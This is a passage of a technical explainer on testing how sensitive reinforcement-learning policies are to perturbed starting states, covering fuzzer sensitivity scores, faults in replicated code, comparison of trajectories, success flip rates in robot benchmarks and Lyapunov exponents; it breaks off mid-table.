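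Suppose the policy earns 310 from the original start and 298 from a copy perturbed by 0.02. The returns differ by 12, so the score is 12/0.02 = 600 units of reward per unit of perturbation. If the return varies smoothly with the starting state, the score is roughly the slope of the return in the direction of Δ, so halving the perturbation barely changes it. But if the return jumps between the two starts, halving the perturbation doubles the score as long as the smaller perturbation still crosses the jump.

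Because the score uses the absolute value, gains count as much as losses. If the policy earns 100 from the original start and 300 from nearly every perturbed copy, the score is high, but the original start is the bad one. A tester who cares only about harm can drop the absolute value and set negative values of r − r_Δ to zero. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, use the signed difference and call it adversarial regret.

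### With and without the division

Mazouni and colleagues define the score as the absolute difference between the two returns, with no division. This can reverse the order of two starting states:

| Start | Difference in return | Size of perturbation | Score with division | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.02 | 600 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |

The fuzzer picks starts in proportion to their scores. If A and B were the only starts, it would pick A 60% of the time with the division and 37.5% of the time without it. The divided score measures sensitivity better here because B's larger difference in reward came from a larger push.

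The division makes no difference when every perturbation has the same size. With random noise, it matters much more in tasks with few variables. When the noise is normally distributed with the same spread in every variable, the standard deviation of its size is about 52% of the average size with two variables, as in the lunar lander task, but only 3.5% with the 406 variables of CARLA.

Dividing by the size of the perturbation is risky when the perturbation is tiny. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues alter only the car's position. If a tester added normally distributed noise to that position, about 0.8% of the draws would fall within a hundredth of a standard deviation of zero. For those draws, a difference in return caused by chance, or by a jump in behaviour, would give a score at least 100 times higher than the same difference would for a perturbation of one standard deviation. A program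 that draws whole numbers can also draw a perturbation of exactly zero, which makes the score 0/0.

Fixing the size of the change in advance avoids both problems. The tester draws a normally distributed number for each variable, divides the list by its Euclidean length and multiplies it by the chosen size. This gives a change of known size in a random direction, and both forms of the score then rank the initial states in the same order.

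The published descriptions don't settle whether the programs include the division, but there is weak evidence that both do. Mazouni and colleagues write that their version strictly follows the pseudocode in the original paper, which includes the division, so their definition may omit it only as shorthand. They also reviewed the original code and reported several departures from the paper, but not a missing division.

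Both programs are public, the original archived as *Qi-Pang/MDPFuzz* (Pang, 2022) and the replication distributed on PyPI. To check whether a program divides by the size of the perturbation, a tester can read the code or run the scoring function on a made-up environment whose return is 1,000 times a single starting variable. The score will be 1,000 for any size of perturbation if the program divides, and will double when the perturbation doubles if it doesn't.

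### The score as a selection weight

Pang and colleagues' algorithm scores each start once, when it adds the start to the pool available for alteration, and keeps that score for the rest of the twelve-hour campaign. An unlucky perturbation can therefore bias the search for hours.

Scoring also takes time away from testing. The algorithm as written runs the policy twice to calculate the score, then again from the unperturbed start to record its return and the states it visits. In a deterministic simulator, the third run repeats the first, so storing the first result would save a third of the work. When Mazouni and colleagues compared the fuzzer with random testing, they counted its initial sample of 1,000 starts towards its budget of 5,000 tests.

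A start with a score of zero is never selected. This is a problem in cart-pole, where a good policy keeps the pole up for all 500 steps from most starts. Both runs then earn 500 and the score is zero, even if a slightly different perturbation would have made the pole fall. If every start in the pool scores zero, the sum is zero and the selection probabilities are undefined, which is why the half-repaired Coop Navi program crashed.

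A single very high score can also dominate the search. In a pool where 999 starts score 10 and one scores 20,000, the fuzzer picks that one two-thirds of the time. This is useful if the start really is that sensitive, but a tiny perturbation or an unmeasured noise floor can produce the same score. Picking a start uniformly at random one time in ten gives every start a chance of being chosen. Capping the scores, or weighting starts by rank, limits the influence of an outlier.

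*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that looks for starts from which a second agent, trained on records of the first agent's runs, earns more than the first. It favours some starts over others using weights that combine measures of diversity, regret and inconsistency, but not local sensitivity. It recalculates the weights of all its starts in every cycle, so it can correct a misleading value.

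### One perturbation is one sample

A score from one random perturbation describes one point near the starting state. If 5% of the possible perturbations cause a large drop in return, a single draw misses them 95% of the time. The chance that n independent draws all miss is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. For a harmful fraction p, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

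n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

or roughly 3/p when p is small.

In a deterministic simulator, 59 draws take 60 runs per start, including the unperturbed run. At the speeds Kang and colleagues recorded for random testing, twelve hours would be enough for about 10,000 starts in MountainCar but only 40 in CARLA. It is therefore reasonable for a CARLA fuzzer to use one draw, as long as nobody later treats its scores as measurements of individual starts.

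A tester who makes many draws has to choose how to summarise them. Suppose every perturbation has size 0.01. From start C, 95% of perturbations change the return by 1 and the other 5% change it by 200. From start D, every perturbation changes the return by 11. The table gives the values that unlimited draws would produce.

| Summary of the scores | Start C | Start D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,095 | 1,100 |
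| Median | 100 | 1,100 |
| 90th percentile | 100 | 1,100 |
| 99th percentile | 20,000 | 1,100 |
| Maximum | 20,000 | 1,100 |

Starts C and D have almost equal means, but C usually hardly reacts and occasionally collapses, while D always reacts a little. A single draw gives C a score of 100 in 95% of cases. A fuzzer choosing between the two would then pick C about 8% of the time, compared with 50% if it used the means.

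Averaging a moderate number of draws doesn't solve this. With 20 draws from C, there is a 36% chance that none of them gives a large drop, in which case the average is 100. The mean is still a sensible summary of the reward lost to small disturbances over many runs, but its estimate is unreliable when most of the loss comes from rare cases.

An upper quantile is better suited to a claim of robustness. If the largest of 59 randomly drawn scores is 700, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of perturbations of the same kind would score 700 or less. The same confidence about 99% of perturbations requires 299 draws. Neither result limits how high the remaining perturbations could score.

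The maximum is the natural choice for a tester looking for failures. It can rise but never fall as the number of draws increases, so comparing maxima between starts is fair only if each start has had the same number of draws.

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) sets out a similar range of options for perturbations to an agent's network rather than to its starting state. It defines expected return under random perturbation, probabilistic robustness and uniform robustness. Uniform robustness is the strictest and, according to the paper, can be too restrictive in practice.

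### Random and worst-case directions

Random draws can miss a harmful direction if few perturbations point close to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) compared random directions with computed ones, using agents trained on six Atari games. The perturbations altered the screen image at every step, so the experiments tested sensitivity to changes in observations rather than in the starting state. Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is the score it would get by always choosing the worst action.

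Random noise caused damage of between 0.03 and 0.08. Korkmaz then computed a harmful direction from one image in one run and added a change in that direction, of the same size as the noise, to every image in another run. This caused damage of between 0.52 and 1. The figures for noise are low because Korkmaz chose a size at which noise would do little harm. But the comparison still shows that a test with random noise can miss severe weaknesses to other changes of the same size.

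The result also depended on the method used to compute the direction. In the game James Bond, one method caused damage of 0.61 and another only 0.02, about the same as random noise. A tester who tried only the weaker method might have concluded that the agent was robust.

The direction that most easily changes the agent's next action may not be the one that reduces its reward the most. In James Bond, using the stronger method to compute a new direction for every image caused damage of only 0.10. The single fixed direction did more harm because it kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. A search for the worst starting state should therefore compare full returns, not just first actions.

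Starting states usually have far fewer variables than images, so the gap between random and worst-case directions is likely to be smaller. If the return varies smoothly and the state has four variables, as in cart-pole, the score in the worst direction is about 2.4 times the average over random directions. With 406 variables, it is about 25 times the average.

In the smooth case, the tester can calculate the worst direction after perturbing each variable separately. Suppose two variables are on a common scale, and the return falls by 300 per unit increase in the first and by 400 per unit increase in the second. The return falls fastest when the two increase together in the ratio 3 to 4, and the score in that direction is √(300² + 400²) = 500. The tester can check this result with one more run, perturbing the initial state in that direction.

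If the return changes discontinuously, the calculation fails and the tester has to search for the most harmful perturbation. A simple method is to start from the most harmful random draw, alter it slightly, rescale it to the permitted size and keep the new version if the return falls further. Repeating this from several random draws reduces the risk of stopping at a perturbation that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall.

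Behzadan and Hsu used a more elaborate search against three cart-pole agents, each trained by a different method. They trained a second agent, the attacker, to choose when to force the first into a bad action. The attacker intervened during the run instead of changing the initial state, but mostly in the first few steps. When it could intervene five times, the agents trained with DQN, PPO2 and A2C lost about 463, 268 and 224 units of reward respectively, out of a maximum of 500. When it could intervene ten times, the difference between the agents largely disappeared, because seven or eight interventions were enough to remove almost all the reward.

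A worst-case score therefore needs a stated limit on the perturbation, and a limit that is too high can make all policies look equally bad. Behzadan and Hsu also warn that their training procedure may not find the best attack. The worst case is at least as bad as the attack a search finds, but it could be worse.

Giving every variable the same limit may be a poor choice too. For perturbed observations, *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) argues that a fixed limit overlooks how much a policy's sensitivity varies between states and between variables, and proposes limits that depend on both. A single limit can also let a search over starting states put the whole perturbation into a variable that would never be so far off in practice.

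Even within sensible limits, the worst case may be very unlikely. It could require dozens of vehicles to be in exact positions that ordinary traffic would almost never produce but an attacker controlling the vehicles could arrange. After finding a harmful initial state, the tester can perturb it at random many times and count how many of the resulting states are also harmful. If most are, the problem is likely to occur without an attacker.

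### Faults in the code, and how to catch them

The two faults in the original Coop Navi code, described earlier, partly hid each other. The program never loaded the perturbed starts, but each run changed the stored starts, so the second run presumably began from a state the first had altered. The difference in return therefore looked like a normal sensitivity score, although it contained no information about the perturbation.

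The altered starts also made many runs very short, because the task was often already over when the run began. After Mazouni and colleagues fixed both faults, the program completed fewer than half as many tests in the same time. Pang and colleagues' count of roughly 531,000 altered starts in twelve hours of Coop Navi is therefore probably inflated.

The repair also changed a conclusion. Pang and colleagues had found more crashes when the fuzzer favoured starts that led to unfamiliar sequences of states. Mazouni and colleagues got the same result for Coop Navi with the faulty code, but after the repair the fuzzer found more failures without this preference. In BipedalWalker, preventing the 20% of alterations that changed nothing had no visible effect on the results.

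Faults like these can spread when researchers reuse code. The *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ* from soarsmu contains a later fuzzer built on Pang's repository, and He and colleagues use that fuzzer in the first stage of their method. Neither program necessarily inherited the faults, but the reuse is a good reason to test the scoring code before relying on it. Kang and colleagues used corrected versions in their comparison and warn that differences between versions may affect published results.

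A few inexpensive checks would catch most of these problems:

- **Use no perturbation.** If the two returns differ in a deterministic simulator, something else has changed between the runs, such as the stored starting state.
- **Use a very large perturbation.** Tilting the pole in cart-pole almost to the angle that ends the run should change the return. If the returns are still the same, the program may not be loading the perturbed start.
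- **Compare each stored start before and after its run.** The comparison needs an independent copy, because a second reference to the same state would change along with it.
- **Count the perturbations that change nothing.** The program should discard them and draw again. It should also calculate the size from the states it reads back from the simulator.
- **Look at the lengths of the runs.** If many end after one or two steps, the pool may contain final states.
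- **Count the scores that are exactly zero.** A large share could mean that the perturbed starts never reached the simulator, or that both runs usually earn the maximum return. Comparing the two trajectories step by step shows which, because runs from different starts should differ from the first state onwards even if they earn the same reward.

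## Comparing what the agent did, not only what it earned

A score based on returns can't distinguish two runs that get the same return in different ways. Suppose a robot crosses a five-by-five grid from the bottom-left cell to the top-right. It receives a reward of -1 for each step and an additional 20 for reaching the goal. The starting state also includes the battery charge, which affects neither movement nor reward. With the battery at 80%, the policy moves up four cells and then right four. At 79%, it moves right first and then up. Both runs take eight steps and have a return of 12, so the sensitivity score is zero, even though the two routes share no cell between the start and the goal.

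At 81%, the robot waits for one step and then follows the original route, earning 11. The return-based score is therefore higher for a one-step delay than for a completely different route. The table compares both runs with the one at 80%. Each distance is the number of moves needed to get from one robot's cell to the other's.

| What the tester compares | 79%: other route | 81%: same route, one step late |
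|---|---|---|
| Return | Differs by 0 | Differs by 1 |
| Success or failure | Same | Same |
| Final cell | Same | Same |
| Distance step by step, added up | 32 | 8 |
| Distance after time alignment, added up | 32 | 0 |
| First eight actions | 8 differ | 2 differ |
| Corner passed on the way | Different | Same |

Any of these comparisons can replace the difference in return in the score, but the tester must measure the noise floor of each one separately.

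### States along the way

To compare runs step by step, the tester scales the variables as described earlier, measures the distance between the two states at each time step, and takes the average or the maximum. The maximum is useful when the runs separate and later rejoin. If one run ends early, the tester has to either stop the comparison there, which leaves out whatever the longer run did next, or hold the shorter run's last state. If the state is held after one walker falls, the measured distance grows at walking speed as the other walker continues.

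The comparison detects the grid robot's change of route, but it overstates the difference between two walkers that have the same gait out of phase. A steady gait is an example of a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states that nearby trajectories settle onto. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found such loops in agents that navigate mazes and play video games. They explain that a system pushed off the loop returns to it, but a shift in its position along the loop, called its phase, can persist for a long time. A walker nudged at the start may therefore recover its gait completely but stay half a stride behind for the rest of the run.

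Suppose a walker's hip swings 30 degrees either side of vertical, following a sine wave. If a second walker has the same swing but lags by a phase φ, the average gap between their hip angles is

(4 × 30° / π) × sin(φ/2).

A perfect copy of the gait that lags by half a stride differs from the original by 38 degrees on average. A walker standing still with its hip vertical would differ by only 19 degrees, so by this measure the copy is twice as far from the original. The copy differs more than the motionless walker does once it lags by more than a sixth of a stride.

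Time alignment removes most of this error. The usual method, dynamic time warping, matches each state in one run with one or more states in the other. It keeps both runs in order, skips nothing and makes the total distance as small as possible. It builds the total from the start of the runs:

D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}.

Here d(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the distance between state i of one run and state j of the other, and D(i, j) is the smallest total distance up to those two states. For the late grid robot, the method matches the extra step at the start with the other robot's starting cell, and the total falls from 8 to 0. For the robot on the other route, the total stays at 32 because no matching brings the routes closer together. For the walkers, only short mismatches remain, around the stumble that caused the lag and at the end of the run.

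Alignment also discards timing differences that may matter. A warehouse robot that stops in a doorway for a minute and then carries on has an aligned distance of zero from one that never stopped. It helps to limit how far the method may shift one run against the other. For a walker, a limit of one stride removes differences in phase but still reveals a long pause. Reporting the size of the shift also helps.

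Li and colleagues compare paths without using timing. They turn each path into a map whose values are highest on the path and fall with distance from it, then compare the maps point by point. This works for runs of different lengths, but the map doesn't record the direction of travel, so a loop gives the same map whether the agent goes clockwise or anticlockwise. They used the method mainly for two-dimensional navigation and warn that it takes a lot of computation in spaces with many dimensions, such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

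### Actions

Counting the steps at which two runs chose different actions avoids the problem of scaling states, but a phase shift can still make similar behaviour look different. Suppose a cart-pole policy balances the pole by pushing left and right on alternate steps. If it is one step late in the perturbed run, its action differs from the original at every step, although it is balancing the pole in the same way. With continuous actions such as steering angles, almost every pair of values differs slightly, so the tester has to measure the size of the difference or set a threshold.

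Even a large difference in actions may have no lasting effect. In the forced-steering experiment, Pang and colleagues changed one of a driving agent's steering decisions two seconds into a run, from 0.02 (almost straight) to 0.5 (a right turn). The agent corrected its steering in the next few frames and drove on normally. They then ran the agent 1,000 times from random starts, for 100 frames (ten seconds) each, and forced the steering fully left or fully right in randomly chosen frames.

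| Share of frames forced | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

These results support counting only crashes when the aim is to find failures, but they are weaker evidence about what happens after a changed start. Each forced turn lasted a tenth of a second, and the policy could correct it in the next frame. If a changed start causes the policy itself to turn right, it may keep turning instead of correcting.

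The forced frames were also scattered through the run. Forcing the same number of frames in a row, all to one side, would probably cause more collisions. Korkmaz's James Bond agent, described earlier, had a similar problem when a fixed disturbance kept pushing it towards the same action.

### Describing a run in a few numbers

A behavioural descriptor reduces a run to a few numbers that capture how the agent did the task. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, use two numbers for each task:

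- **Lunar lander:** the horizontal position and vertical speed when the craft first touches the ground.
- **BipedalWalker:** the angle of the body and its position relative to the goal, both averaged over the run.
- **Taxi:** the number of actions before picking up the passenger, and the number from then until the drop-off.

Averaging deals with the gait-phase problem without alignment, because the average over many strides hardly depends on where in the stride the run began. But it discards the order of events. A robot that leans forward for half the run and backward for the other half can have the same average angle as one that stays upright. Counting actions, as the Taxi descriptor does, would miss the grid robot's change of route, since both routes take eight steps.

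In the lunar lander results, runs that failed in different ways could end in nearly the same state, which a comparison of final states would miss. Mazouni and colleagues used two search methods that look for varied behaviour. As measured by the descriptor, these found 189% and 138% more kinds of failing behaviour than random testing did, but the final states of the failed runs were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the landers touched down in different places and later hit the same edge of the landscape. The descriptor, however, misses any differences that arise after the lander first touches the ground.

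To count distinct behaviours, they divide the range of descriptor values into a grid of 50 by 50 bins. This is risky for a paired comparison because two almost identical runs can fall in different bins and count as different, while two runs that differ by nearly the width of a bin can count as the same. Measuring the distance between the descriptors avoids this problem, as does sorting the runs into clusters if the clusters are well separated.

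A change of strategy may be visible before the task is finished. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, tested policies that control a simulated two-armed humanoid robot as it picks up an apple. The best hand to use depends on where the apple is. Across 17 starting poses, changing the pose could switch the hand the policy favoured even when the apple hadn't moved. From one pose, a policy repeatedly favoured the right hand when the apple was on the left.

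Their descriptor compares how much movement the policy commands on each side of the body before the grasp:

H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L),

where A_R and A_L are the average amounts of movement on the right and left. If the right side moves three times as much as the left, H is 0.5. A value near zero is ambiguous, since both hands may be moving equally or neither may be moving much. Jung and Park also exchanged selected joint angles between two poses that led to different behaviour. This showed that the angles of two joints in the right arm could switch the preference, which comparing whole poses would not have revealed.

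### Robots that start in a different pose

Robotics studies most often compare whether the task succeeded. Many recent tests use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for these models. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the starting angles of the robot arm's joints by between 0.1 and 0.5. If these values are in radians, the usual unit, the changes are about 6 to 29 degrees, which is a moderate change of pose and much larger than the tiny tilt of the walker's torso.

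| Model | Success from standard starts | Success from changed starts |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% |

UniVLA had the highest success rate from changed starts among the ten models tested. Fei and colleagues then built a public benchmark from these tests, removing tasks that all or most of the models had solved and rebalancing the rest. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from changed starts is 31.9% on this version, so the models look somewhat more fragile on the public benchmark than in the original tests.

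Some newer models still have this weakness. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% success on the standard tasks and 60.77% (942 of 1,550) from changed starts. The model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lost 36.5 percentage points when the starting pose changed, more than for any other change in the benchmark. But *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success from changed starts, two points below its result on the standard tasks and 6.5 points above its best competitor.

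### What an average drop hides

These results compare average success rates, which don't show how many individual starts changed outcome. With paired rollouts, the tester can separately count the successes lost and gained. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails.

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene partway through a task, for instance by moving the target or the camera, and compared each run with one that was identical up to that point. They didn't change the starting state, but the counting works in the same way. The table gives the results for one model, MolmoAct2, across 8,000 pairs of runs.

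| | Succeeded with the change | Failed with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without it | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Failed without it | 264 | 1,309 |

The success rate fell by (1,336 − 264)/8,000, or 13.4 percentage points. The flip rate was (1,336 + 264)/8,000, or 20%. The model failed 20.8% of the cases it had solved without the change. The drop in success rate understates this because the gains offset some of the losses.

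An agent's success rate can stay almost the same while many individual outcomes change, because gains and losses cancel. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) applied six kinds of disturbance to 400 matched cases, first separately and then all together. One was a shift in the arm's starting position and orientation, scaled by the spacing between the benchmark's own starts. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under every separate disturbance but failed under the combination in 54 cases. In another 55, it failed under at least one separate disturbance but succeeded under the combination. The net difference was one case (0.25 percentage points), although the outcome changed in 27.25% of cases. These figures compare combined disturbances with separate ones, not changed starts with unchanged ones.

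Some flips may be due to chance. If every run independently succeeds with probability p, two runs from the same start have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. But if 90% of starts always succeed and 10% always fail, the flip rate without a perturbation is zero, even though the average success rate is the same. The tester therefore has to run each unperturbed start at least twice to measure the flip rate without a perturbation.

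Three of Sawada and Kasahara's policies choose their actions partly at random. Repeating the tests of these policies with another random seed changed the rates of gains and losses by less than three points each. These stable rates don't rule out chance, because flips caused purely by chance would also occur at a steady rate. OpenVLA-OFT isn't one of the three, so random choices by the policy don't explain its flips.

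McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It excludes pairs with matching outcomes and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining pairs at least as unevenly. For 14 losses and 4 gains, the probability is about 3%. Zhang and colleagues use this test. *Mulligan* (2026) also uses it to compare policies on a physical robot from matched starts, and reports a 95% interval for the difference in success rate.

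A policy could have 30 losses and 30 gains in 100 pairs and show no significant difference on McNemar's test, despite a flip rate of 60%. McNemar's test looks for a change in average success, so the tester should also report the flip rate.

The choice of starts can also make gains impossible. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller and, for one task, measured the effect of perturbations from eight starts. The unperturbed run had succeeded from all eight, so the perturbations could lower the number of successes but not raise it. In a larger test of the same task, the model succeeded in 42 of 50 runs. If luck played a part in the eight successes, repeating those runs without any perturbation might produce a failure or two.

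### When both runs succeed

Two successful runs can still differ in ways that matter. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm moving a bowl onto a plate. After a change in camera angle, the arm still succeeds, but it drops the bowl on the way and has to pick it up again.

The study measured how long successful runs took, how far the arm moved, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the motion was. It tested three models under the seven kinds of perturbation in LIBERO-Plus, including changes to the robot's starting pose. Some models had similar success rates under the same perturbation but differed substantially in how their successful runs changed.

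Measuring jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, requires some care. Higham and colleagues calculate it from four successive positions of the robot's hand:

(xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / (Δt)³.

They record ten positions per second, so Δt is 0.1 seconds and dividing by its cube multiplies the numerator by 1,000. A one-millimetre deviation in a single position can therefore change the result by 3 m/s³. They report the 95th percentile as well as the mean, so that the average doesn't hide a few violent movements.

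For each task, they compare all successful runs under a perturbation with all successful runs without it. If the perturbation causes many failures, the remaining successes may come mostly from easier starts. A perturbation could make the robot slower from every start and still leave the average duration of successful runs unchanged if the slowest runs now fail. Paired rollouts avoid this problem if the tester compares only starts where both runs succeeded and reports how many pairs this leaves out.

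## How fast nearby runs separate

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two runs separate, which can't be determined from the final gap between them. Two runs that drift apart slowly over 1,000 steps can end with the same gap as two that separate completely within 60. The exponent also explains why a sensitivity score can grow a thousandfold when the tester changes only the size of the perturbation.

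### Exponents and their signs

If a small gap between two runs grows by the same factor at every step, its size after t steps is

‖Δ‖ × e^(λt),

where λ is the exponent. With λ = 0.1 per step the gap grows by about 10.5% at each step, and with λ = −0.1 it shrinks by about 9.5%. Real gaps grow faster at some steps than at others, so the formal definition averages over an endless run and lets the initial perturbation shrink towards zero:

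λ₁ = lim(t→∞) lim(‖Δ‖→0) (1/t) ln(‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖ / ‖Δ‖).

Here sₜ and ŝₜ are the states of the original and perturbed runs at step t. The formula gives the maximal Lyapunov exponent because almost any perturbation has some component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates.

A system with N state variables has N exponents. As the runs proceed, a tiny ball of starting states around the original one deforms into an ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the growth rate of one of its axes. The sum of the exponents, λ_Σ, gives the growth rate of its volume. If there are two exponents, 0.1 and −0.3, then after 50 steps one axis is 148 times its initial length and the other is less than a millionth of its initial length. The area has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its original value, even though nearby runs have moved far apart.

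Young and Pugeault, in the 2024 paper, classify systems by these two signs:

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Class | Nearby runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate, but stay within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate without staying in such a region |

This is a rule of thumb, because a negative sum means that volumes shrink, which doesn't guarantee that the runs stay within a limited region or keep wandering inside it. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that an unstable balance point can also have a positive exponent without any chaos. For example, a pencil standing on its tip falls left or right depending on a tiny tilt, and then lies still. A tester should therefore also look at the trajectories before calling a policy's behaviour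 chaotic.

For some bodies, no policy can reach the stable class. The walker's 18 state variables include the horizontal position of its torso. If the floor is the same everywhere and the policy can't observe that position, a walker that starts 10⁻⁴ metres further forward will make exactly the same movements, 10⁻⁴ metres further forward. The gap stays constant, so one exponent is zero and the maximal exponent can't be lower than that.

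### Estimating the exponent

Exponential growth soon runs out of room. Once two walkers are in unrelated parts of their stride, the gap between them stops growing, which is known as saturation. Suppose the true exponent is 0.1614 per step and the gap can't exceed 1. A gap of 10⁻⁴ then saturates after

ln(1/10⁻⁴) / 0.1614 ≈ 57 steps.

Comparing the gap at the start with the gap after 1,000 steps would give a rate of ln(10⁴)/1000, or 0.0092, about a seventeenth of the true rate. The result would be the same for any other policy whose runs saturate at the same gap.

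Young and Pugeault avoid this with a method that Giancarlo Benettin and three co-authors published in 1980. It repeatedly shrinks the gap before it can saturate:

1. Draw a starting state and make one perturbed copy for each state variable, at a distance of 10⁻⁴. The walker needs 18 copies.
2. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps.
3. Take the gaps between the copies and the original in order, and remove from each gap any part that points along the earlier ones. Without this step, known as Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, all the gaps would turn towards the fastest-growing direction and the tester would measure the same exponent 18 times.
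4. Record the natural logarithm of the factor by which each remaining gap has grown.
5. Rescale each gap to 10⁻⁴ without changing its new direction, and place the copies at those distances from the original's current state.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the run has lasted 1,000 steps, then divide each total by 1,000.

At 0.1614 per step, a gap grows about fivefold in 10 steps, so it never gets much larger than 5×10⁻⁴. Each 10-step round adds 1.614 to the total, so 100 rounds give 161.4, an average of 0.1614 per step.

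Young and Pugeault did this from 20 starts for each trained policy, and trained three policies with different random seeds for every combination of task and training method. For the walker, the 20 starts take as much simulation as 380 full runs per policy. Measuring only the maximal exponent requires a single copy per start, which reduces the total to 40 runs.

The exponent is defined over an endless run, so this procedure gives only a finite-time estimate. When Young and Pugeault varied the number of rounds from 1 to 100, the estimate had settled by 100, which is good evidence that 1,000 steps were enough for these tasks. But an average can hide a short burst of growth. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 for the first 100 steps, while a robot gets to its feet, and −0.05 for the remaining 900. The average is (50 − 45)/1000, or 0.005, so the policy looks almost stable. A real perturbation of 10⁻⁴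 would saturate after 19 steps, and the two robots might never again be close enough for the later shrinking to matter. The rescaled copies can't show this because they always stay near the original. Plotting the growth in each round would reveal the burst.

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault instead calculate the exponent from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how a tiny change in each state variable affects the next state. The tester multiplies a gap by the Jacobian at every step to find how it grows, so they don't need to run a perturbed copy or choose a perturbation size. They do need derivatives of both the simulator and the policy, and derivatives can miss the effect of a sudden jump.

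It's worth testing the code on a system with a known exponent. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) used the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and their estimates converged to its exponent of 0.906 per second.

### Units, and what the second run is allowed to do

Young and Pugeault don't state the unit of their exponents, but their definition counts time in environment steps, which implies a rate per step. Their experiment with the walker's torso angle fits this reading, because the runs separated visibly after about 50 steps. Over 50 steps, a rate of 0.16 per step multiplies a gap by about 3,000, while 0.16 per second would only about double it, even if every step lasted a tenth of a second. The match is rough because the walker in that experiment had a different type of policy from the one with the exponent of 0.1614, but only the rate per step is plausible.

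Rates per step are hard to compare between tasks whose steps differ in duration. An exponent of 0.1 per step is 2 per second for a policy that acts 20 times a second and 10 per second for one that acts 100 times a second.

Exponents also depend on whether the policy can react to the perturbation. Young and Pugeault let the policy choose new actions in the perturbed copy, so their exponents describe the body and the policy together. Shah and colleagues leave out the policy's reaction and add up only the positive exponents. This sum is the rate at which the body, left uncorrected, would produce distinguishable trajectories. Agents trained with this sum as their only reward learned to balance a triple pendulum upright. An upright pendulum falls quickly if nothing corrects it, so it scores highly on this measure even when the policy holds it steady, whereas exponents that include the policy's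 reaction can be low.

### Results on seven tasks

Young and Pugeault compared Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) with TD3, a related method, and with Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on futures the model predicts. In their simplest task, Pointmass, the policy moves a point to a target. In Cartpole Swingup, it swings a pole up and then balances it, and in Cheetah Run, it controls a two-dimensional running body.

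| Tasks | States, SAC and TD3 | States, Dreamer V3 | Rewards, all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass, Cartpole Balance, Cartpole Swingup | Stable | Chaotic | Negative exponent |
| Walker Stand, Walker Walk, Walker Run, Cheetah Run | Chaotic | Chaotic | Positive exponent |

Young and Pugeault attribute the stable results to the reward functions. The three simple tasks reward the policy for holding the system in one place, which encourages all of its state variables to converge. In *GIFT* they give the contrasting example of Humanoid Walk, whose reward depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed. The policy gets no direct reward for controlling the arms, so small differences there can grow.

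The exponent for rewards is calculated by treating the sequence of rewards as a trajectory with one variable. This is a looser use of the exponent, because the next reward depends on the whole state, not just the current reward. It still shows whether a small change to the state leads to growing differences in reward. In the three simple tasks, the states under Dreamer V3 separated but the rewards converged.

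In Walker Walk, Young and Pugeault also perturbed one initial state of an SAC policy in a fixed direction, varying only the size of the perturbation. Some sizes greatly reduced the total reward, even though the policy performed well on average. This is a serious problem for a test that tries only one size, because another size might give a very different result.

### Training policies whose runs separate more slowly

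The regularised version of Dreamer V3 described earlier is trained with a penalty on the variance between predicted futures. The model's predictions are partly random, so Young and Pugeault have it predict three futures from the same state. They measure how much these differ at each step, both in the predicted states and in the model's internal memory, and add the total to the training loss. Training therefore favours actions whose consequences vary less.

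The table gives the maximal exponents and, in brackets, the number of steps a gap of 10⁻⁴ would take to reach 1.

| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 (283) | −0.0275 (never) | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 (370) | 0.0231 (399) | 978.6 | 970.5 |
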